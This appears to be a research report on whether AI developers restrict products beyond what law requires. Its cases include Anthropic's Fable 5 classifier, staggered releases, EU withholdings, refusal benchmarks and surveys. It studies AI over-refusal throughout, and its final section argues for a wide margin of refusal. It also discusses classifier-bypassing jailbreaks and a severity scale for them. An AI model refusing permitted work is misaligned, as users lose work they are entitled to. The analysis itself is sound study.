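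Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests could affect many people. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 a million harmless coding requests in a day and attackers try the reported technique 100 times. The classifier stops at least 99 of those attempts. If it also flags an extra 0.5 percent of the harmless requests, 5,000 of them go to a weaker model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the blocked attempts would have done, and by Anthropic's account they would have done almost none. The 99 percent figure also applies only to that technique, and attackers can look for others.

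The classifier is in some ways better evidence of overcompliance than the shutdown. Anthropic considered the behaviour in the report harmless, and no statute or regulation required the company to block it. Anthropic blocked it anyway, and the government lifted the controls. This was overcompliance unless the government had set the restriction as a condition.

It is hard to tell which of these happened. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed. The department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. It did not define either condition or offer a hearing or an appeal.

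A developer in this position faces an unclear standard and a very large penalty, two conditions that economic models associate with overcompliance. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary process. By mid-July, OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers after a government request. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Earlier access could reveal real dangers before release, but it could also lead developers to block whatever they think might alarm an official.

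A classifier with a wide safety margin blocks some harmless requests, and a user who gets one of them answered has "bypassed" the classifier. Opus 4.8 could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, but nobody would call that a jailbreak, because Opus 4.8 does not block it. A developer that blocks more harmless requests will therefore receive more reports of bypasses, and its model will look less safe to an official who counts reports without judging their seriousness.

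### The biology update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a more accurate one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. If a clinic's staff had been getting 100 fallbacks a week from questions about laboratory results and symptoms, they might now get about 15, though the change would depend on what they asked.

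Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. It then checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the old and new versions miss, so outsiders cannot confirm that the improvement did not reduce safety.

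Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. It defends the restriction by pointing out that useful and dangerous work can look the same. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The company plans to give verified researchers wider access.

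The excess refusals came from Anthropic's decision to launch with almost all biology questions blocked and refine the classifier later. The June order did not concern biology, and no law changed biology's status between June and August. Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The more accurate classifier took until August. A rule that pressed developers to release safe models fast, or punished them for any gap in safeguards in the first weeks, would tend to produce the same kind of broad refusal.

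### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on four scores.

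| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

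Adding the scores gives a provisional level. Developers may not lower it, but they may raise it, for example if they can't fix the problem soon or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easily people can find and use it.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the bypass that led to the June order would also be CJS-0.

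This result suits Anthropic, which helped write the scale and would be judged by it. The comparison with existing tools is sensible for a single jailbreak, because blocking one model achieves little if ten others will do the same thing. But the comparison could also excuse a gradual loss of safety. If several developers release models that can help attackers a little, each can score zero because the others' models offer the same help, even though together they have made attacks easier than they were a year before.

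With the scale, officials who thought the bypass was serious could have said in June which of Anthropic's scores was wrong, and CAISI could have tested that claim. But the scale is an early draft that does not bind the government. It also measures only what attackers gain from a jailbreak, so an official deciding whether to withdraw a model would have to consider separately what its other users would lose.

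## AI products withheld, blocked by country or narrowed

Most restrictions on AI products are harder to trace to a law than Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5. A government may make a non-binding request, or a company may leave a feature out of its European version for several reasons.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. One of its objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. OpenAI had blocked Italian users from ChatGPT by 1 April. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information, an age check and a form for users to object to the use of their data in training.

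OpenAI's block was compliance, because a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing what the user typed. It was also fairly narrow, since GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout.

The case is more useful as a measure of what happens when an AI product disappears. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days, but that figure covered only finished software releases by users who had listed an employer or other organisation.

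A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and counted most kinds of coding work over four working days. They no longer found an overall loss.

| Version | Users | What they did on a given day | Average chance | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
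| 2023 | With a listed organisation | Published a release | 2.4% | −1.2 points |
| 2024 | All | Any coding output | 23.1% | +0.6 points (could be chance) |
| 2024 | Less experienced | Any coding output | 23.4% | +1.9 points |
| 2024 | Experienced | Any coding output | 22.9% | −0.8 points (could be chance) |
| 2024 | Experienced | Closed a reported issue | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

Less experienced programmers apparently got slightly more done without ChatGPT, perhaps because the 2023 model gave them faulty code that they couldn't fix. But Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so some would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the clearest remaining result was that project owners accepted more of the less experienced users' edits during the block. Models are far better at programming now, so a similar block today would probably harm programmers' work more.

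Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's scale, where 100 is peak search interest. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' addresses, rose by about 9 percent over the week. Anyone who reached ChatGPT this way still gave personal data to OpenAI. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the block was probably more effective in offices than at home.

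### Requests that were not quite law

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory defined neither term. A minister soon said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and lawyers doubted that it was binding. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels instead.

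On 12 March, between the two versions of the advisory, Google announced that its chatbot Gemini would stop answering many questions about India's coming election. Gemini referred people to Google Search instead. The timing suggests the advisory was the cause, particularly as a minister had accused Gemini in February of breaking Indian law with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

But Google had announced in December 2023 that it would limit which election questions it would answer worldwide in 2024, including in the United States. It kept the limits in India even after the ministry withdrew the demand for permission. The advisory therefore explains little of what Google did, although the quarrel over Modi may have made the company apply its policy more strictly in India. Voters could still get the information, because Google directed them to another of its products.

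The American government's influence on OpenAI is much easier to see. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller versions to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, and that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release but not limits this severe.

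OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of its most powerful model, although no published rule required it to. The voluntary system promised in President Trump's executive order of 2 June did not exist yet, and agencies had until 1 August to design it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company sent officials the names of customers and officials gave feedback.

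OpenAI would probably have been cautious anyway. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company chose a phased release partly because it was uncertain how people might combine the model with other tools. A source also told Axios for *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release when Anthropic withdrew its models. The excess is therefore the difference between the staggered release OpenAI had in mind and a list of 20 customers.

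Whether that excess counts as overcompliance depends on why OpenAI accepted the limits. If it did so to avoid an order like the one Anthropic had just received, which would have been a severe penalty, it was overcomplying. OpenAI described the preview as the "strongest path to broader availability". By that account, it accepted a short delay in return for official support. The two motives are hard to separate, because the order against Anthropic was part of the reason official support was valuable.

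The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls such requests "de facto licensing", and Roytburg and Nolan quote a similar complaint from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. If these critics are right, OpenAI did roughly what the real rule required, and the executive order is a poor guide to that rule.

The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after a 13-day delay. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. The delay improved safety somewhat if those changes closed real gaps in the safeguards. But if they only made the model refuse more, they may have hindered cyber defenders, who OpenAI said were already losing access to its best tools because of the restrictions.

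### Features missing from Europe

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union that year. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and make purchases inside other apps, competing assistants must be able to do so too.

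The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is very probably why Apple is withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, because Europeans can still use it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The European Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the other two devices. The EU's privacy law and AI Act apply to all four, so they cannot be the reason for the difference. Apple's decision in China also fits the scope of local law. Apple is withholding Siri AI there on all its devices, as Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* notes, and a company needs official clearance to offer generative AI to the Chinese public.

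Apple's delay of Siri AI in the European Union is not necessarily overcompliance. Apple says it offered to build an intermediary through which rival assistants could work safely, and to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. The Commission refused. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, saying that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". He also said that Apple had simply asked for an exemption. Apple's and Regnier's statements can both be true, because the DMA lets Apple launch Siri AI whenever it likes, provided that rivals get equal access on the same day.

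On the regulator's reading, Apple would have broken the law by launching on its preferred schedule. Waiting until it can offer equal access is compliance with a burdensome rule. It would be overcompliance if Apple had a lawful and reasonably safe design ready and held it back for fear of a fine, which can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The DMA lets platforms take "strictly necessary and proportionate" security measures, and the dispute is largely about what that phrase permits.

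Withholding a product can also be a bargaining move. Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, reports that critics saw Apple's announcement as a deliberate attempt to put pressure on the EU. A company that only wants to avoid a fine has no need to publicize a missing feature, but Apple issued an unusually sharp press release accusing regulators of an "extreme interpretation" of the law. Three weeks later, with the launch still blocked, its chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*).

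Apple's earlier delays partly support its complaint about the work involved. In September 2025, Apple (2025) said it had to postpone live translation through its AirPods earphones in the EU while engineers made sure that other companies could not listen in on conversations. The feature arrived that December, although the DMA had not changed. But Godard (2026), in *iPhone, iPad, Mac*, reports that iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac and reached other countries in 2024, was still missing in the EU in October 2026. Two years is a long time for an engineering delay, so Apple may have decided that the feature was not worth the trouble of opening it to competitors.

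A pure bluff would be expensive, since Apple has to sell Europeans a phone without its main new feature. Most likely, Apple faces a real cost and is also using the feature's absence to argue for a different rule. That would give it a reason to describe the law as stricter than it is.

In July 2024 Meta said it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence that September gave companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. The text-only versions stayed available. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because all the Llama 4 models were multimodal, European developers got none of them.

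No court or regulator had forbidden Meta from releasing these models in the EU. Ireland's data protection authority had asked Meta in June 2024 to pause training on Europeans' public posts, which left it unclear what Meta could do with Europeans' photographs. But Meta planned to release the same models in Britain, where the data protection law is almost identical, so the wording of the law cannot have been the whole reason. Meta may have expected stricter enforcement in the EU, in which case withholding the models looks like overcompliance, or it may have wanted European politicians to notice what their companies were missing.

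European developers could switch to other open models, including French and Chinese ones, and Meta had already trained its models and offered them everywhere else. The exclusion therefore protected Meta much more clearly than it protected anyone whose photographs were in the training data.

### Leaving a state

American states have different laws but share a language and an app market, which makes them easier to compare. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties that can reach $10,000 per violation. Most likely because of the law, the start-up Slingshot AI then blocked people in Illinois from using Ash, its mental health chatbot, while continuing to offer it in most of the country.

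It is less clear whether Slingshot had to leave Illinois. The state defines therapy broadly, as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Around the same time, a competitor, Earkick, changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". Slingshot overcomplied if a new label is enough to satisfy the law, but if legality depends on the conversation itself, Slingshot did what the law required and any app that changed only its label may be breaking it.

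Ash also showed its Illinois users a message urging them to write to their legislators and complaining that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general-purpose chatbots free to cause harm. This was lobbying, but the point about substitution is fair. A lonely person in Chicago who loses Ash can have much the same conversation with ChatGPT, which nobody designed for the purpose. Whether that is worse depends on how well each product handles a user in crisis.

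Laws to protect minors have had a similar effect on small services. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi rather than comply with a new state law that required it to check every user's age and get parents' consent for minors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. It stayed in Britain, where it had to check only people who wanted adult content or certain features. Bluesky had a few dozen employees and evidently found Britain's requirements manageable but Mississippi's too burdensome. It left Mississippi at least as much because the rule was burdensome, though clear, as because it feared misreading it.

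In November 2025 the companion chatbot service Character.AI stopped users under 18 everywhere from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which went well beyond what any state's law required. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, due to take effect in January, that required reminders, warnings and safeguards for minors but did not ban their use of the chatbots. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits from parents whose children had died or harmed themselves, so it had reason to fear large damages whatever California did, and to think that the product was dangerous. The company overcomplied with the California law, but its decision may have been right.

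### Why refusal rates cannot show the cause

A company can also narrow a product without announcing it, by letting the model refuse more requests. Researchers measure unnecessary refusals with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *OR-Bench* (2024), which generates such requests automatically, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

The 2024 scores are for models that developers have long since replaced. Refusal rates on such tests are also higher than ordinary users would see, because the tests consist entirely of difficult cases. If a model refuses 20 percent of the requests on a list like this, and one in 200 real requests is as difficult, users would see such a refusal once in every 1,000 requests. A shop's security consultant, who asks difficult questions all day, would see a rate much closer to 20 percent.

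Neither number measures the law's effect. A model may refuse the shopkeeper because its training examples were crude, because the developer feared bad press, or because a lawyer asked for it. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused many harmless requests before any government order existed. OpenAI warned GPT-5.6 users that the model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, particularly where attack and defence look alike at first. It presented this as a technical problem to fix with users' feedback.

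Comparing a chatbot's refusal rates in different places, before and after one of them passes a law, could isolate the law's effect. Suppose a chatbot refuses 8 percent of a fixed set of questions about anxiety in both Illinois and Ohio. Illinois then passes its law on AI therapy, and the rates rise to 14 percent in Illinois and 10 percent in Ohio. Ohio's 2-point rise presumably comes from an update to the model. The remaining 4 points in Illinois are probably due to the law, if nothing else changed there at the same time.

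This method fails when a company applies the strictest state's rule everywhere, because both rates would rise to 14 percent and the law would seem to have no effect. Researchers would then have to compare dates, ideally by sending the same questions to the old and new versions of the model while both are available. They would also need to ask unrelated questions, such as ones about chemistry, to see whether the new version had become more cautious in general.

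### Political questions in Chinese models

Chinese models offer the best evidence so far that law shapes refusals. China's rules for public AI services require answers to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the state. Developers of public chatbots must pass a security assessment. These standards are vague, and a company that fails to meet them can lose its home market.

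*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to isolate the role of politics. Researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 sensitive social issues "in China", and then on the same issues without naming the country. All the questions were in Mandarin, so differences in language could not affect the comparison. Sometimes the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that a filter around the model, rather than the model's training, blocked the answer.

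Comparing a model's refusal rates across languages is less reliable. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models refused political questions most often in Russian, as one would expect if their makers were worried about Russian law. But the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and the French model Mistral refused most often in Arabic, which no Chinese or French law explains. Some of the responses counted as refusals were statements that the model had no information about a politician.

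*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), the most recent study, suggests that Chinese developers restrict more than the state's own censors once did. Research on Chinese social media in the early 2010s found that censors often tolerated criticism of the government and concentrated on posts that could bring people onto the streets. The 2026 study tested whether AI models make the same distinction. The models did refuse requests for help with organising people much more often than other requests, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and in support of the government. But the Chinese models also refused 42 percent of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone.

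When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, the three that completed the task correctly classified 95 percent of the mere criticism as non-mobilising. Their developers have therefore either chosen to block more than the old line required or trained the models too crudely to apply this distinction when answering. A developer that could lose its licence has good reason to block more than it has to. The authorities may also have become stricter since the 2010s, in which case some of these refusals would be plain compliance.

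China's technical standard for generative AI services limits over-blocking. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of a second set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and history. Each company prepares its own questions, so it can meet the 5 percent limit by filling the second set with easy ones.

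### New York's missing audits

Unclear rules can also lead to undercompliance, as New York City's law on bias audits of automated hiring tools shows. Under the city's rules, in force since July 2023, the law covers a tool only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet any of these conditions.

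The duty is also vague. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. An employer that feared a penalty could have responded to these doubts by posting an audit it might not have needed, but hardly any of the employers that the student investigators checked had posted one.

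Small fines are part of the explanation. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that they start at $500. Each day of use is a separate violation, so the fines can add up, but only if the city detects the violations, and its enforcement has been weak.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than paying a fine. The audit must report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer that posts this figure gives every rejected woman evidence for a lawsuit. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble may well decide to post nothing. Fear of penalties can therefore lead an employer to ignore a disclosure law, just as it can lead a firm to make its chatbot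 refuse harmless questions.

Some of the missing audits could be a result of overcompliance. An employer that scrapped a useful and fair hiring tool because it did not understand the law would also have no audit on its website. To find such cases, researchers would need to know which companies used these tools before July 2023 and which of them stopped.

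## What AI developers say in surveys and interviews

Records show what firms did but seldom why, as with the missing audits in New York. Researchers can ask people inside the companies, but their answers are hard to use because companies that criticise a law often mix together three claims: that it is expensive to obey, that it is unclear, and that they have restricted more than it requires. Only the last claim describes overcompliance. Companies give plenty of evidence that AI rules are expensive and unclear, but almost none that they went further than the rules required.

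### Fifteen interviews about the AI Act

The most detailed study is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 people, all in September and October 2025. The researchers chose participants to cover different industries, large and small companies, and civil society groups. The companies they name include SAP, BMW, the online bank N26 and the translation company DeepL, but none of the leading American AI developers.

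The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists Kilian as a board member of the association and chief executive of CertifAI, which tests AI systems. A sample like this can show how some companies reason about the law, but not how common that reasoning is.

Most participants supported the Act's aims. They were most unsure which risk category a product belongs in, which matters because high-risk systems carry much heavier duties. One interviewee was still asking whether a product was prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. BMW said the Act's definition of a "safety component" might cover more car parts than the existing vehicle approval rules do. It also asked who is responsible after a company fine-tunes (further trains) another developer's model for its own purposes.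 If the fine-tuning uses more than a certain amount of computing, the company takes on duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as having a strategy for complying with copyright law.

To check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups fairly, a company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but the GDPR restricts the use of that data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body, said that small firms did not know how to comply with both the GDPR and the rules on bias testing.

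Other complaints were about cost alone. The bank N26 knows what it has to document but objects to doing it twice. It estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 percent with a German banking rule it already follows.

### What the companies did about it

Several participants described doing less than the Act would require. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment company Empion, complained that companies that take the Act seriously bear the cost of complying while others ignore it, because no authority is enforcing it yet. An industrial engineering company was deciding whether to go "beyond compliance" at once, wait, or meet the basic requirements and count on mild penalties. Its representative disliked the last option, though the economic models predict that firms will choose it when small violations bring small fines.

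Some firms changed their product descriptions to seem less exposed to the Act, stressing distinctions that it does not recognise. The therapy app Earkick did much the same.

Hacker and colleagues also report that some companies limit or avoid high-risk AI, even when they lose business by doing so. This is the study's closest evidence of overcompliance, but it includes no example of a product that a company gave up for this reason. The companies may have been trying to reduce paperwork rather than avoid fines.

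Carsten Kraus, an interviewee, described customers who want a machine that watches the face of the person in front of it and stops automatically. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but exempts medical and safety uses, so such a machine may well be lawful. If so, a factory owner who gave up the idea because of the ban would be overcomplying. Kraus said that customers become unsure what they may do, but he did not say that any of them cancelled. Zerhusen's customers also hesitate, but she said that her company was not losing deals over it.

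The interviews also revealed pressure from customers, which the economic models leave out. Tiplu sells software that helps to write medical letters and is not a medical device. Its head of compliance said that some customers now ask suppliers in tenders to promise that a product "currently and in the future meets all legal requirements that may apply". No supplier can be sure of that, so a cautious one might decide not to bid. The customer's terms would then have kept a lawful product out of use before any regulator had looked at it.

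### Projects that nobody finished

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. They sorted the reasons into six groups and looked for them in two sets of cases. The first set came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies, where 91 of 2,109 entries ended with an abandoned system. For the second, practitioners described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned but were not. A case could have several reasons.

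| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities within the organisation | 10 | 9 |
| Money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Law ranks third in the database and last in the survey. (The paper's text gives slightly different counts for some groups, including 38 for law, which still puts it third.) The rankings differ because the database collects scandals, and developers had already released 85 percent of the abandoned systems in it. The legal concerns there mostly involved data protection and rules for particular fields, such as laws against discrimination in housing and hiring, which a company obeys when it withdraws a hiring tool that discriminates.

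Only one project in the survey had a legal problem, an AI tool to support software engineers. It also had problems in all five other groups, so it might have failed under any law.

These low rankings provide little evidence about over-blocking, because Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that developers had only changed or later brought back. They would therefore not count Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT, the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, or a chatbot that started refusing more questions.

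### Surveys of readiness

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* cites a growing number of studies and surveys to support the view that legal uncertainty makes companies hesitate to invest and leaves them unevenly prepared. One is Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), for which a polling company questioned 500 German business decision-makers as the Act came into force.

In Deloitte's survey, 52.3 percent of respondents expected the Act to hold back innovation. While 38.9 percent expected it to bring more legal certainty, 34.8 percent did not, a difference well within the survey's margin of error. More than half of companies, 53.8 percent, had taken none of the steps Deloitte listed, such as setting up a task force. This shows that companies were unevenly prepared, but it does not establish that uncertainty made them hesitate.

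Their inactivity does not look like overcompliance, but it was not yet undercompliance either, because most of the duties were still two years away. A year later, Dutch entrepreneurs were still largely unfamiliar with the Act, according to *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, a survey of 651 of them by the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK).

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveyed companies with at least ten employees and asked those that had considered AI but did not use it for their reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), reports the 2025 results. The most common reason was a lack of expertise, cited by 70.3 percent, while 53.6 percent cited unclear legal consequences. The companies asked for reasons were only 11.1 percent of the total, so about 6 percent of all companies cited unclear legal consequences.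 Companies could give several reasons, and some may have been right to fear that their plan was illegal.

British regulators' 2024 survey of 118 financial firms counted regulatory burden separately from lack of clarity. According to JD Supra's *Regulators Publish Third UK Financial Services Artificial Intelligence Survey*, 23 percent of firms named the burden of the Consumer Duty, 20 percent named the burden of other FCA rules, and 18 percent named a lack of clarity. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work for good outcomes for their retail customers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the largest constraint outside regulation was the safety, security and robustness of the models. A bank may therefore keep a chatbot away from customers because it doesn't trust the model rather than because of regulation.

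### Warnings to investors

US public companies must describe their most significant risks in a yearly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024.

The researchers then read the AI warnings of 50 companies closely. Legal risks were the most common, with an average of 11 sentences per company, compared with eight on competition and five on harms to society. But legal risks also include compliance costs, lawsuits and intellectual property, so legal uncertainty accounts for only part of the total. For example, an investment fund run by Blackstone warned about costs, saying the EU's AI Act could bring "additional compliance burdens, higher administrative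 costs and significant penalties".

The reports are also a poor guide to what companies fear. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk, while adding one more vague warning has almost no downside. Banks face the same imbalance when they report harmless transfers to avoid a fine. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found generic language in all the groups they studied, and 26 percent of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description. If some of those companies thought the risk was trivial, their warnings were a mild form of overcompliance.

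### How much of this is overcompliance

The App Association, a trade group, surveyed more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, Britain and the United States in 2025. More than a third of the European and British developers said that they had removed or downgraded features "to comply" with rules. Taken literally, that answer describes compliance, and it does not show whether any of them cut more than they had to. Regulation had delayed launches for 58 percent of these developers and for 44 percent of the Americans, although the United States has no comparable federal AI law, as Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* points out.

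Only the Bertelsmann study, among the interviews, surveys and filings described here, directly supports the claim that companies restrict themselves more than AI law requires, but it makes only a general statement and gives no case that an outsider could check. The experiment in which managers planned to use less AI after a reminder of existing law is stronger evidence, though it measured only intentions. Overcompliance may be common despite this thin evidence, since hardly anyone has asked companies what they gave up and whether the law would have allowed it.

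### Reasons to doubt the answers

Companies gain from complaining if complaints lead to lighter rules. The App Association, which campaigns against Europe's approach, estimated that a 12-month delay in getting new AI models costs a small European firm $313,000 in lost savings. It started from yearly operating costs of $1.75 million and multiplied them by four percentages:

- 85 percent, the share of firms that save money with AI
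- 60 percent, the share that face delays
- 50 percent, the assumed share of savings that depends on the delayed models
- 70 percent, the share of the loss that remains after workarounds

The calculation leaves out how much money AI saves. The median saving in the association's own survey was 8.9 percent of costs, and including it reduces the loss to about $28,000.

Civil society groups in the Bertelsmann study were suspicious for a similar reason. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said companies had helped cause the delays in putting the Act into practice and then used those delays as an argument for reopening it.

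The same incentive may lead companies to hide overcompliance. A company that wants a lighter law will stress what the law forces it to do. If it admitted restricting more than the law required, officials could reply that the restriction was its own choice. Companies also have good reason not to admit breaking the law, and Zerhusen said that "others" ignored the Act.

Abandoned projects are hard to survey because their teams move on and start-ups that never opened cannot answer a questionnaire. The practitioners who responded to Chappidi and Singh described 23 AI projects that they thought had been right to continue and only 12 that their organisations had abandoned. Finding one legal problem among 17 cases may therefore understate the role of law, especially since fear of liability would tend to stop a project early, before anyone had written much down.

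Even the people who remain may not fully know how the law affected what their company built. Suppose an engineer never proposes a tool for reading medical scans because she expects the lawyers to refuse it. The head of compliance never learns of the idea and may honestly tell a researcher that the law has stopped nothing. Or suppose a manager at another company cancels a product because it is selling badly, but tells his staff that the legal department was the reason. Most participants in the survey said that their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system, so researchers may have no document with which to correct either account.

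Public explanations can be just as incomplete. Critics had complained that Stanford University's language model Alpaca spread misinformation, but when the university took the model down, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online.

### Asking about motive

Despite these problems, interviews can reveal reasoning that records don't show. An outsider who saw the engineering company meet only the Act's basic requirements could not tell whether it had misread the law, run out of money or decided that the fine would be small. Its representative could say which of these the company was considering.

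It may be most useful to ask developers what would make them resume an abandoned project. Chappidi and Singh asked practitioners when their organisations might do so. The answers they quote mention staff with more time, a longer schedule and a close partnership with front-line organisations, but not clearer law. A company that had dropped a product because of an ambiguous rule would presumably ask for official guidance or a court ruling. One that had dropped it because of compliance costs would ask for a cheaper procedure, and one that had never trusted the product would not revive it even if the law changed.

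## Whether broad restriction makes AI safer

A developer that refuses more than the law requires may make the public safer, just as paper mills made rivers cleaner by discharging less than their permits allowed. No study has measured whether AI developers' extra refusals prevent more harm than they cause. That probably depends most on how many attackers can switch to another tool. In cybersecurity many already can, so very broad restrictions are likely to hinder defenders more than attackers. The case for broad restrictions is stronger in biology, where the worst possible harm is greater and a model's answers are only part of what an attacker needs.

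### The case for a wide margin

The argument for broad restriction has three premises: AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, developers cannot yet precisely separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and restricting more than necessary gives them time to learn how. If all three are true, a developer should refuse too much at first and relax later, because blocking a feature, unlike a pandemic, can be undone.

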